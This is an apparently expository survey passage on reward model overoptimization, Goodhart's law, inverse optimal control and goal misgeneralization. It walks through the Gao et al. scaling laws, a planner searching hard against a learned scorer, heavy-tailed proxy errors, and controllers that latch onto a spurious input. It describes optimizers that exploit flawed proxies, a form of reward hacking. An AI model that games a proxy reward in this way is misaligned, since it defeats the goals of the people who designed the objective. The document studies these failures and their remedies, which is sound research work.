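In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and a language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this training affects the true quality of the responses. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs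 of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

They then optimized against the proxies in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose and later fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

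best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n formula is the Gaussian parabola, with α = √2|v|cos θ and β = c. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. (A peak at 18 nats, as in the example, would take about 180 million samples.)

The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold, and it declines more slowly than the parabola after the peak. The parabola returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at e² ≈ 7.4 times. If both peak at 18 nats, the parabola reaches zero at 72 nats and the reinforcement learning curve at 133.

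The data do not always distinguish the two shapes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, and measures quality using GPT-4's judgements. The logarithmic formula fitted those results well, but a parabola in d had a similar error. A match between the Gaussian example and a fitted curve is therefore weak evidence that the two have the same cause.

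The example helps explain what α and β might stand for. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score then rises linearly with the proxy score, with a slope equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. If the two variances are equal, each extra proxy point raises the expected gold score by half a point. This kind of noise reduces the gain from optimization but cannot make the expected gold score fall.

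Noise alone does not explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues associate noise with α and this second effect with β, much as the wrong angle and the missing penalty have separate terms in the parabola.

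β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The size of the language model mattered less than expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in scores, so KL divergences are not comparable between the two methods.

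Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. An optimizer with M comparisons and a KL budget of k nats can gain at most

σ√(2·min{k, log(1 + 2pM)})

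where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2k), is the straight line that the Gaussian parabola would follow with a perfect direction and no penalty. The second arises because the comparisons carry no information about responses that never appear in them, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of the 2M or fewer that do.

This implies that the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the budget is about 13 nats, and ten times as much data would add 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their model describes the limit on what an optimizer can gain, not the decline in true performance beyond that limit. With the proxy constructed in their proof,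 further optimization is useless but does no serious harm.

### A planner that searches against a learned reward

"Goodhart in the Planner" takes its name from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In it, Bakshi and Bose study simulated robots that choose actions by *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI). At each step, the planner takes a 20-step plan from a *cloned policy*, a network trained to imitate earlier behaviour, and makes 256 noisy copies of it. A learned reward model, the *scorer*, rates each copy. The planner takes a weighted average of the copies, executes the first action, and repeats the process. Lowering the *temperature* λ makes the weights favour high scores more, so the planner optimizes the score more strongly.

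Their theorem concerns how hard the planner can safely search from a single state. Let e be the scorer's error on a plan, and σ the standard deviation of e across the 256 plans. (An error common to all of them would not affect the choice.) Let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner raises or lowers the weight of plan i relative to equal weights, and let s be the root mean square of wᵢ − 1. The square of s is the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²), another measure of how far the planner has moved from its starting distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the true gain differs from the gain the scorer predicts by at most σs, so the planner can guarantee

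predicted gain − σs

and no more, since some error with that spread attains the bound. The theorem finds the weights that make this guarantee as large as possible:

- If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the best choice is equal weights, meaning no search.
- If σ is smaller, each plan above a cutoff should get weight in proportion to its excess score, with the temperature chosen so that λs = σ.

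The planner knows λ and s, so it can apply this stopping rule if it has an estimate of σ.

The standard method has no such protection. As the temperature approaches zero, it puts all its weight on the top-scoring of the 256 plans, and s rises to √255, or about 16. If the scores are Gaussian, that plan scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Hard search can therefore guarantee a gain only if σ is below about 18% of the scores' standard deviation, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.98 between the scores and the true returns.

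Bakshi and Bose tested five main tasks. Two use simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each. These agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other three tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. An artificial teacher that was right on 86% to 88% of pairs supplied most of the labels for the arm. Bakshi and Bose also labelled drawer and plate clips themselves without knowing the true returns, and were right on more than 97% of the pairs they felt able to decide. The table shows the average true return. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, hard search uses 0.01, and the calibrated rule applies the theorem with an estimate of σ.

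| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 | 539 |
| Drawer, 500 artificial | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 artificial | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 | 959 |

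Hard search against a learned scorer did worse than the cloned policy in every row. On Hopper, some of the loss came from the planner, since hard search did badly there even with the true reward. The window-opening task was an exception, as search helped at every label budget. More labels made search safe on the drawer task, where 2,000 artificial labels raised the hard-search return to 948, but not on the plate task, where the return was 319.

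The most accurate labels, a set of 300 from humans, led to the worst result. The scorer trained on them predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly, but when the planner searched hard for high-scoring plans, it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs that the labeller had marked as too close to call. The drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs when they put every pair in its true order, and also when they dropped 55 pairs at random. It never opened when they dropped the 55 close pairs. The planner chooses among plans that are nearly alike, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

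Accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide for the same reason. The drawer scorer with 500 artificial labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores had only a 0.07 correlation with the true returns of the planner's own candidates. Multiplying this correlation by √2 and the spread of the true returns should give the initial slope of the true return as d increases, just as |v|cos θ does in the Gaussian example. The predicted slope was accurate to within 6% in eleven of thirteen settings. Within each task, the results also fell near a parabola of the same form as before, ad − bd². True return peaked at a d of about 1 for the two walkers and fell from the start for the drawer and the plate.

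To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose took 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and counted how often the scorer ranked them correctly. The rule based on this estimate succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate, and they call it the safest fix they tested. Much of that safety comes from how little the planner searches under the rule. Averaging the candidates with equal weights scores 852 on the drawer and 1,051 on the plate, at least as good as the rule's results. With the human-label scorer, the rule resulted in no search at all. The most effective remedy was spending half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own trajectories, which raised the hard-search return from 504 to 834.

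The figures in the table rely on pairs ranked by their true returns, which nobody would have for a real robot. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied on the scorer too much, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, it opened in all 10. Independent mistakes by the person checking make the rule rely less on the scorer, but mistakes that the checker shares with the scorer count as agreement. Adjusting for the large number of ties restored 10 successes out of 10 in the first case. That adjustment corrects for people declining to judge close pairs and would not reveal a preference that the labeller and the scorer both have wrong.

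### When errors have heavy tails

The planner's theorem holds for every error with a given standard deviation. Many models of proxies make the more convenient assumption that the errors are Gaussian. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how much the results depend on this assumption. They model the measure as the goal plus an independent error, select the top fraction of options by the measure, and study how well the selected options achieve the goal as that fraction shrinks.

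If the goal and the error are both Gaussian, harder selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal improves up to a point and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, so that extreme values are far more common, the goal improves and then falls back to the average it would have with no selection. By then, options pass the threshold because of enormous errors, and a good option is barely more likely to pass than a bad one. In the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% is risky even when the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.99.

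Limiting KL divergence does not solve this problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous proxy reward.

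If the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a small change in the distribution of outcomes can greatly raise the average proxy reward. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above a million then occurs once in 10¹² draws. Raising its frequency to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of about 0.00015 nats. If the error were Gaussian with variance 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50 nats.

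Kwa and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" when the true reward ends up no better than before optimization, a milder outcome than the word suggests. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for extreme inputs to the larger model, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

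This reassurance requires the error to be independent of the true reward as well as light-tailed. In the one-step Gaussian example, the proxy's error is (w − v)·x + (c/2)|x|², which is light-tailed, but the true reward still falls without limit. The error is largest for the extreme choices that the designer most dislikes, so the proxy ranks them highly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting hard on the proxy then drives the expected goal to minus infinity.

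*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. If goal and error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, selection on the proxy raises the goal without limit, even when the two are correlated. If the goal is exponential and a heavy-tailed error tends to be large when the goal is small, selection drives the goal to its minimum of zero. Here a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the harm.

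These results show why a Gaussian model can miss the worst case. When goal and proxy are jointly Gaussian, the expected goal is linear in the proxy, so it cannot rise and then fall. Extreme errors are also so rare that an optimizer must move far to exploit them. The one-step example has a turning point only because its true reward is quadratic. An LQG problem has the same limitation because its noise is Gaussian by definition.

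### Penalizing distance from a trusted policy

Limits on chi-squared divergence hold up better against rare, extreme errors, because this measure punishes large increases in the probability of an outcome much more heavily. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to turn their definition of reward hacking, which compares a policy with a trusted reference policy, into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

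true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here the χ² divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state and action, whereas RLHF commonly compares only the actions they choose in a given state. Two policies that choose similar actions in every state can still reach very different states over many steps. For example, a slightly lower feedback gain can cause a controller to drop a pole it would otherwise keep balanced.

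In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a simulated controller gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. With a KL penalty on actions, the true reward was −73.4, no better than the reference policy's. With a chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions, it was −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

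The guarantee is very conservative. In the Gaussian example, χ² equals e^(2d²) − 1, which grows very quickly with d. With a correlation of about 0.6, direct calculation shows that the bound no longer guarantees any improvement after about 0.4 nats, although the true reward keeps rising until 18 nats. The penalty worked well in the experiments because the actual errors were less harmful than the worst errors the bound allows for.

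### Corners in finite decision problems

In the regulator and the Gaussian example, the true reward shifts smoothly from rising to falling. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how the shift can also be abrupt in problems with finitely many states and actions. In the space of visit frequencies that Skalse and colleagues used for their proof, the possible policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. An optimizer that follows the steepest route moves in the direction of the proxy until it hits a face, then slides along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward rises at first, but it may start to fall when the optimizer hits a face and changes direction.

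True reward can rise and then fall as an optimizer increases a proxy, even when both are linear and the feasible region is a triangle. Suppose the triangle has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the true reward is y, and the proxy is x + y/2. Starting from (0, 0), the optimizer moves in a straight line to (1, 0.5) on the sloping side, and the true reward rises from 0 to 0.5. The proxy is highest at (2, 0), so the optimizer then moves along the side to that corner, and the true reward falls back to 0.

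Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimization of a proxy increases. They generated grid worlds, trees and random decision problems, with pairs of reward functions at various distances from each other. The true reward followed this pattern in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so a wrong proxy does not always produce overoptimization.

They also derive a stopping rule for a designer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. The rule stops the optimizer when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the triangle this threshold is 1. The proxy rises by 1.12 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.67 on the second, so the optimizer stops at (1, 0.5), the best point on its path.

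The rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle, so it can stop while the actual true reward is still rising. If the true reward in the triangle were 0.8x − 0.6y, it would make the same angle with the proxy, but continuing to (2, 0) would raise it from 0.5 to 1.6. In the experiments, stopping early prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The designer also needs a correct bound on θ, because if the bound is too small, the rule may stop too late to help.

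### Limiting what the optimizer can do

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely optimize it. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on the outcome. They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold between the value of the best policy chosen without any information and the much lower value of fully optimizing a reward unrelated to the true one. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies still, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it.

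Their first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, identically distributed and unrelated to what the agent can attain. Avoiding catastrophe then requires the proxy to carry at least

(1/p)·D bits of information about the true reward

where p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The factor D grows as the value of optimizing an unrelated reward approaches zero. Loosely, D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p the number of safe outcomes the proxy must identify so that at least one is likely to be attainable.

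Marklund and colleagues argue that the total could be millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, but this depends heavily on the inputs. With p at one in a million, a safety threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated reward (including the theorem's allowance for variance), the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The independence assumption also means the agent can't learn about one outcome from another. A second theorem allows rewards to be constant within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can be just as large, because whole groups may be as hard to attain as single outcomes.

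Limiting the agent's capability can make it worthwhile to optimize an imperfect proxy. Marklund and colleagues penalize the agent's KL divergence from the best uninformed policies and prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some positive level of optimization pressure do better than any uninformed policy, provided only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The intuition comes from the covariance identity. If a proxy has even a slight positive covariance with the true reward among those policies, the first small amount of optimization helps.

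The theorem does not establish how much optimization pressure is right, or that a given proxy is suitable. In the regulator with r = 10, capping the gain anywhere between 0 and 0.62 would leave the designer better off than using no control. But a designer who knew the true effort weight well enough to calculate that range could have put that weight in the cost function.

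## When observed behaviour fits many different costs

A designer who cannot write down the true weights could try to infer them by watching an expert do the task. *Inverse optimal control* means recovering a cost from the behaviour of an expert who minimizes it, and machine learning researchers call much the same problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. The reward models in RLHF also infer an objective from people, but they are trained on people's judgements of outputs instead of their actions. Many costs can explain the same actions equally well, so an observer who settles on the wrong cost may predict the expert perfectly until the task changes.

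### Kalman's question

The engineer Rudolf Kalman started the subject in 1964 with a paper titled *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He asked whether a given controller minimizes any quadratic cost at all. For the scalar regulator, we can find out by solving the earlier formulas for the weights instead of the gain:

p = rK/(b(a − bK)), q = p(1 − a(a − bK))

With a = 1.2 and b = r = 1, a gain of 1.00 implies p = 5 and q = 3.8. No positive weights can produce a stabilizing gain outside the range from 0.37 to 1.2, and for such a gain the formulas give a negative p or q.

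With one state, the observer can recover the ratio of q to r, which is all that affects behaviour. Two states are enough to break this. Picture a cart on a frictionless track with position x₁ and velocity x₂, where the controller chooses the force u. Time is now continuous, so a prime marks a rate of change:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u

The cost is the integral over time of q₁x₁² + 2sx₁x₂ + q₂x₂² + u². In matrix terms, R = 1 and Q has q₁ and q₂ on its diagonal and s off it. The Riccati equation and the gain in continuous time are

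AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0, K = R⁻¹BᵀP

For the cart, they reduce to two equations for the gain K = (k₁, k₂):

k₁² = q₁, k₂² = q₂ + 2k₁

A gain of (1, 1) brings the cart to rest at the target, but no permissible cost makes it optimal, because it would require q₂ = −1, a reward for speed. Kalman's general test for a system with one input is that a stabilizing gain is optimal for some cost if and only if |1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| is at least 1 at every frequency ω. For the cart, this means k₂² must be at least 2k₁. Systems with several inputs must meet further conditions. For example, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, require the eigenvalues of KB to be real and, in the sign convention used here, nonnegative.

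### Two costs with the same controller

The off-diagonal weight s appears in neither equation for the cart's gain. If q₁ = q₂ = 1, the best gain is (1, 1.73) whether s is 0 or 0.9. The second cost contains the extra term 1.8x₁x₂, which on this cart is 0.9 times the rate of change of x₁², so its integral depends only on where the cart starts and ends. For any controller that brings the cart to rest at zero, the integral is −0.9 times the square of the starting position. An observer could not tell the two costs apart even with perfect recordings from every starting point.

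In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Yu and Ni (2026) prove the general version for tasks of fixed length, in which a matrix H sets the cost of the final state. Take any symmetric matrix S with SB = 0 and any number τ, and replace

Q by Q + τ(AᵀS + SA), and H by H − τS

Whatever the controller does, the total cost then changes by −τx₀ᵀSx₀, where x₀ is the starting state. For the cart, S has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A nonzero S exists whenever the system has fewer inputs than states. With n states and m independent inputs, the possible choices of S form a family with (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 dimensions. The family has one dimension for the cart and 36 for a system with 12 states and 4 inputs, whose Q has 78 independent entries.

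Yu and Ni call this ambiguity potential shaping, after a technique in reinforcement learning. Designers often add bonus rewards to help an agent learn faster, but a badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step leaves the best policy unchanged, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. The discounted bonuses cancel from one step to the next, leaving a total that the agent cannot influence.

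For the cart, Φ is −0.9x₁² and there is no discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds for any dynamics because the bonus depends on the state the system reaches. The term 1.8x₁x₂ lacks this guarantee because it is a fixed formula in position and velocity, which matches the change in x₁² only while x₁' = x₂.

### The same costs on a different system

If x₁ instead decays by itself, with x₁' = −0.5x₁ + x₂, the rate of change of x₁² becomes 2x₁x₂ − x₁². The extra term 1.8x₁x₂ is then 0.9 times that rate of change plus 0.9x₁², so the second cost acts as if the weight on x₁² were 1.9 instead of 1. In general, if x₁' = cx₁ + x₂ and the extra term is 2sx₁x₂, the effective weight on x₁² is q₁ − 2cs.

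Suppose the true cost has s = 0. The table compares two observers of the original cart. One infers the cost with s = 0.9 and computes the best controller under that cost for each new system, while the other copies the gain (1, 1.73). The percentages show how far the true cost exceeds its minimum when x₁ starts at 1 and x₂ at 0. They were calculated from the formulas.

| System | Best gain for the true cost | Gain from the inferred cost | Excess with inferred cost | Excess with copied gain |
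|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = x₂ | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1.73) | 0% | 0% |
| x₁' = −0.5x₁ + x₂ | (0.43, 1.37) | (0.69, 1.55) | 4% | 14% |
| x₁' = x₁ + x₂ | (4.61, 3.20) | (3.15, 2.70) | 43% | infinite |

The inferred cost leads to the wrong controller on both new systems, but that controller still does better than the copied gain. In the last row, x₁ grows unless the controller acts, and the copied gain is too weak to prevent this. The inferred cost penalizes every movement of the state, so the controller that minimizes it stabilizes any system that can be stabilized.

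Even that reassurance depends on which of the matching costs the observer picks. Setting s to exactly 1 also gives a gain of (1, 1.73) on the original cart. The state then enters the cost only through (x₁ + x₂)². On the system with x₁' = x₁ + x₂, this penalizes the speed at which x₁ changes but not its distance from zero. Starting from x₁ = 1, the best controller for this cost lets x₁ rise to 1.71 and holds it there for ever, while the true cost grows without limit. The fault is the failure of detectability described earlier, but here it appears only after the move to the new system. (Controllers trained on the correct cost can also generalize wrongly, for different reasons.)

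### When the data determine the cost

In *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, Zhang and Ringh (2023) show when this ambiguity arises in discrete time. The expert minimizes the long-run average cost, and the observer knows A, B and R and wants to recover Q. The behaviour always determines Q if the system has as many independent inputs as state variables. With fewer inputs, a Q that penalizes every nonzero state (a positive definite Q) can never be uniquely recovered, and a Q that ignores some nonzero states may or may not be. They give an example where Q penalizes only one of two state variables and other matrices still produce the same gain.

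They also construct an estimator whose gain converges to the expert's as the number of recorded trajectories grows, even when Q cannot be recovered. They consider this enough to predict the expert's behaviour, which is true as long as the system stays the same.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies an expert who plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again, as many practical controllers do. The cost may also include terms linear in the state and the action. With n state variables and m action variables, the expert's action always has the form Mx + b, where x is the state. M and b together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so no amount of data can determine more than m(n + 1) unknown cost parameters. Without the linear terms, b is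 zero and the limit falls to mn. Even within these limits, the cost cannot be identified if another permissible cost reproduces every observed action.

Additional observations soon stop helping. Once the observer has recorded the expert's exact actions at several states, another observation adds nothing if its state lies in the *affine hull* of the earlier ones, which is the line through them for two states and usually a plane for three. Without linear cost terms, the observer can also treat the origin as a known point, so in a system with two state variables, there is nothing more to learn after two observations in different directions.

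By the same argument, an inferred cost can predict actions correctly even when the true cost can't be recovered. Jin and colleagues prove that all costs consistent with the data predict the same action at each state in the affine hull of the observed states. Outside the hull, the prediction error is at most the distance to the hull times the size of the difference between the true and inferred M. If only the linear terms are unknown, a single observation makes the predictions exact everywhere, although it can't separate the linear terms in the state from those in the action. These guarantees assume that the dynamics and the planning horizon do not change.

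Their numerical test changes the horizon and uses a version of the cart with time steps of 0.2. The observer knows R and infers Q from eight observations of an expert who plans 10 steps ahead. Q has three independent entries, one more than the limit mn = 2, so the data cannot determine it. The inferred matrix differed from the true one by 0.24, or about 11% of its size.

Jin and colleagues then used the inferred cost to predict what the expert would do at 1,000 new states when planning only 4 or 2 steps ahead. The average errors were 0.16 and 0.38, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a copied gain. As with the cart, an imperfect cost transferred better than a copied policy. Noise of 5% in the recorded actions barely changed the results. A method that wrongly treated the recording as one long plan had about twice as much error as theirs on exact data, but did about as well on noisy data.

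### What reduces the ambiguity

Watching the same expert control a second system can determine a weight that the first leaves unknown. On the original cart, the gain determines only q₁ and q₂. On the system with x₁' = −0.5x₁ + x₂, it determines q₂ and the sum q₁ + s, so the two recordings together determine all three weights. However, the second system has to differ enough from the first. With x₁' = −0.05x₁ + x₂, the observer learns q₁ + 0.1s, and an error of 0.05 in that sum becomes an error of 0.5 in s. Someone also has to provide the second system, and the observer has to assume that the expert controls it equally well and for the same purpose.

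A deadline can have a similar effect. Over a task of length T, the extra term 1.8x₁x₂ adds 0.9 times the square of the final position to the cart's cost, so an expert with s = 0.9 corrects the position more strongly as the end approaches. But an expert with s = 0 and a larger penalty on the final position would behave identically, so the observer needs to know something about the final cost to tell the two apart.

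Yu and Ni assume that H = αQ for a known number α. This removes the ambiguity in the cart because shaping changes the off-diagonal entry of Q but the top left entry of H, so the two matrices cannot stay proportional. Their observer also starts without knowing A or B. With a constant gain, the recordings would determine only A − BK, which many pairs of A and B can produce. Near a deadline the gain varies with time, and if it varies in enough directions, only one pair fits. Yu and Ni prove that the recordings then determine A, B, Q and R, provided that the starting states are varied enough, the overall scale of R is fixed, and every permissible change in the weights would violate the conditions for optimality. The result depends on the assumption about α, which the recordings may not be able to test. If that assumption is wrong, the method can return precise but incorrect estimates.

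The conditions for recovering a cost depend on what the observer does not know. If the observer knows Q and the final cost but not R, Cao and colleagues show that the time-varying gain determines R if and only if the gain's rows are linearly independent over the whole task. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies an expert steering towards a target that the observer does not know. For a system with n states, its sufficient conditions include known dynamics, a known task length of at least 2n, and at least n + 1 trajectories that vary enough to separate the effect of the target from that of the state. The observer can then recover Q and R up to a common scale, but can recover the target only in directions that Q penalizes. The paper also applies the method to agents moving in formation, where the pattern of links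 between agents restricts the form of Q, and shows that using this restriction lowers its bound on the error.

### Recoverable in principle and in practice

An observer may be unable to recover a cost from noisy data even when exact data would determine it. In the scalar regulator, state weights of 0.01 and 0.001 produce almost the same gain, so an observer who can measure the gain only to within 0.01 cannot reliably tell them apart. Confusing them does little harm in an endless task but more in one with a deadline. Because behaviour in LQR depends only weakly on the weights, using the wrong weights does little harm, but the weights are also hard to infer from behaviour.

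Yu and Ni measure this weakness with an index, defined as the smallest violation of the optimality conditions that a unit-size change in the weights can cause. If the index is zero, some change in the weights has no visible effect. If it is positive but small, their bound on the error in the inferred cost is large, because the bound has the index in its denominator.

They tested the effect on a simulated system with four states and two inputs, adding noise of about 3% of the signal. The average error in the estimated cost was about 5% when they used the full two seconds of each recording. It rose to 66% when they estimated the cost from only the first ten samples, less than a tenth of a second, even though their estimate of the dynamics was almost as accurate. They then built a controller from each inferred model and ran it on the true system. The average squared deviation from the expert's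 trajectories, relative to the size of those trajectories, was less than 0.1% for the controller based on the full recordings and 53% for the one based on ten samples.

More demonstrations reduce the effect of noise, but slowly. In another of Yu and Ni's simulations, with two masses joined by springs, increasing the number of demonstrations from 30 to 1,000 cut the median error in the cost from 6.4% to 1.6%. Yu and Ni also assumed in these simulations that Q and R were diagonal. For the cart, that assumption alone would rule out s = 0.9, even if that were the true value.

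## Goal misgeneralization in linear controllers

An observer who infers a cost from behaviour has to choose among several that fit. Learning a controller by trial and error can involve a similar ambiguity even when the designer has written down the correct cost, because many controllers may achieve the lowest possible cost on the training data. The learning algorithm determines which of these controllers the designer gets, and they can behave very differently once conditions change.

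### A controller that relies on the wrong input

The regulator x' = ax + bu with a = 0.9 and b = q = r = 1 settles without control and has an optimal gain K of 0.54. Suppose the controller has two inputs, the state x and a feature that equals mx throughout training, such as a second sensor that measures x in different units. During training, its action is −(k₁x + k₂mx), so the cost depends only on the sum k₁ + mk₂. Any pair of weights with a sum of 0.54 in this expression is optimal.

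Gradient descent picks one of these pairs. The slope of the cost with respect to k₂ is always m times the slope with respect to k₁, so if both weights start at zero, k₂ stays m times as large as k₁. Training ends at

k₁ = K/(1 + m²), k₂ = mK/(1 + m²)

With m = 2, the feature supplies 80% of the gain, simply because its numbers are larger.

Now let the feature change sign after training, as if someone had wired the second sensor backwards. The effective gain becomes k₁ − mk₂, or

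K(1 − m²)/(1 + m²)

Direct calculation gives:

| Feature scale m | Gain after the flip | Factor a − b × gain | True cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| 1.2 | −0.10 | 0.997 | 166 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 1.22 | infinite |

When m is above about 1.21, the controller destabilizes a system that would have settled without it. The training cost is 1.48 in every row, so it can't be used to predict this failure.

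### Distractors in many dimensions

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that agents relied on the wrong input in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The researchers trained agents on 47 levels, with a reward for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target training reward of 5,000. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

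They then reproduced the problem in LQR. The controller receives two blocks of numbers, by default 100 and 1,000 long. The first block is a fixed rotation of the state. The second, the *distractor*, is a random linear image of the state that changes from one level to the next. Each block contains everything the controller needs. On a single training level, putting any fraction α of the optimal gain on the first block and 1 − α on the distractor is optimal, but only α = 1 is optimal across all levels.

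For a one-step problem, Song and colleagues derive an exact formula for the expected cost on a new level. The formula implies that if the weights start at zero and the distractors of N training levels do not overlap, gradient descent gives the first block N/(N + 1) of the correct gain. With one level the split is even, as in the scalar example with m = 1.

Random starting weights can do far more harm. Gradient descent never changes the components of the weights that are orthogonal to every training observation, so these keep their random values and disturb the controller on new levels. With 10 state variables, 1,000 distractor variables, 10 training levels and starting weights of variance 1, the formula gives an expected cost of about 50, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Less than 0.05 of the 50 comes from the split between the blocks.

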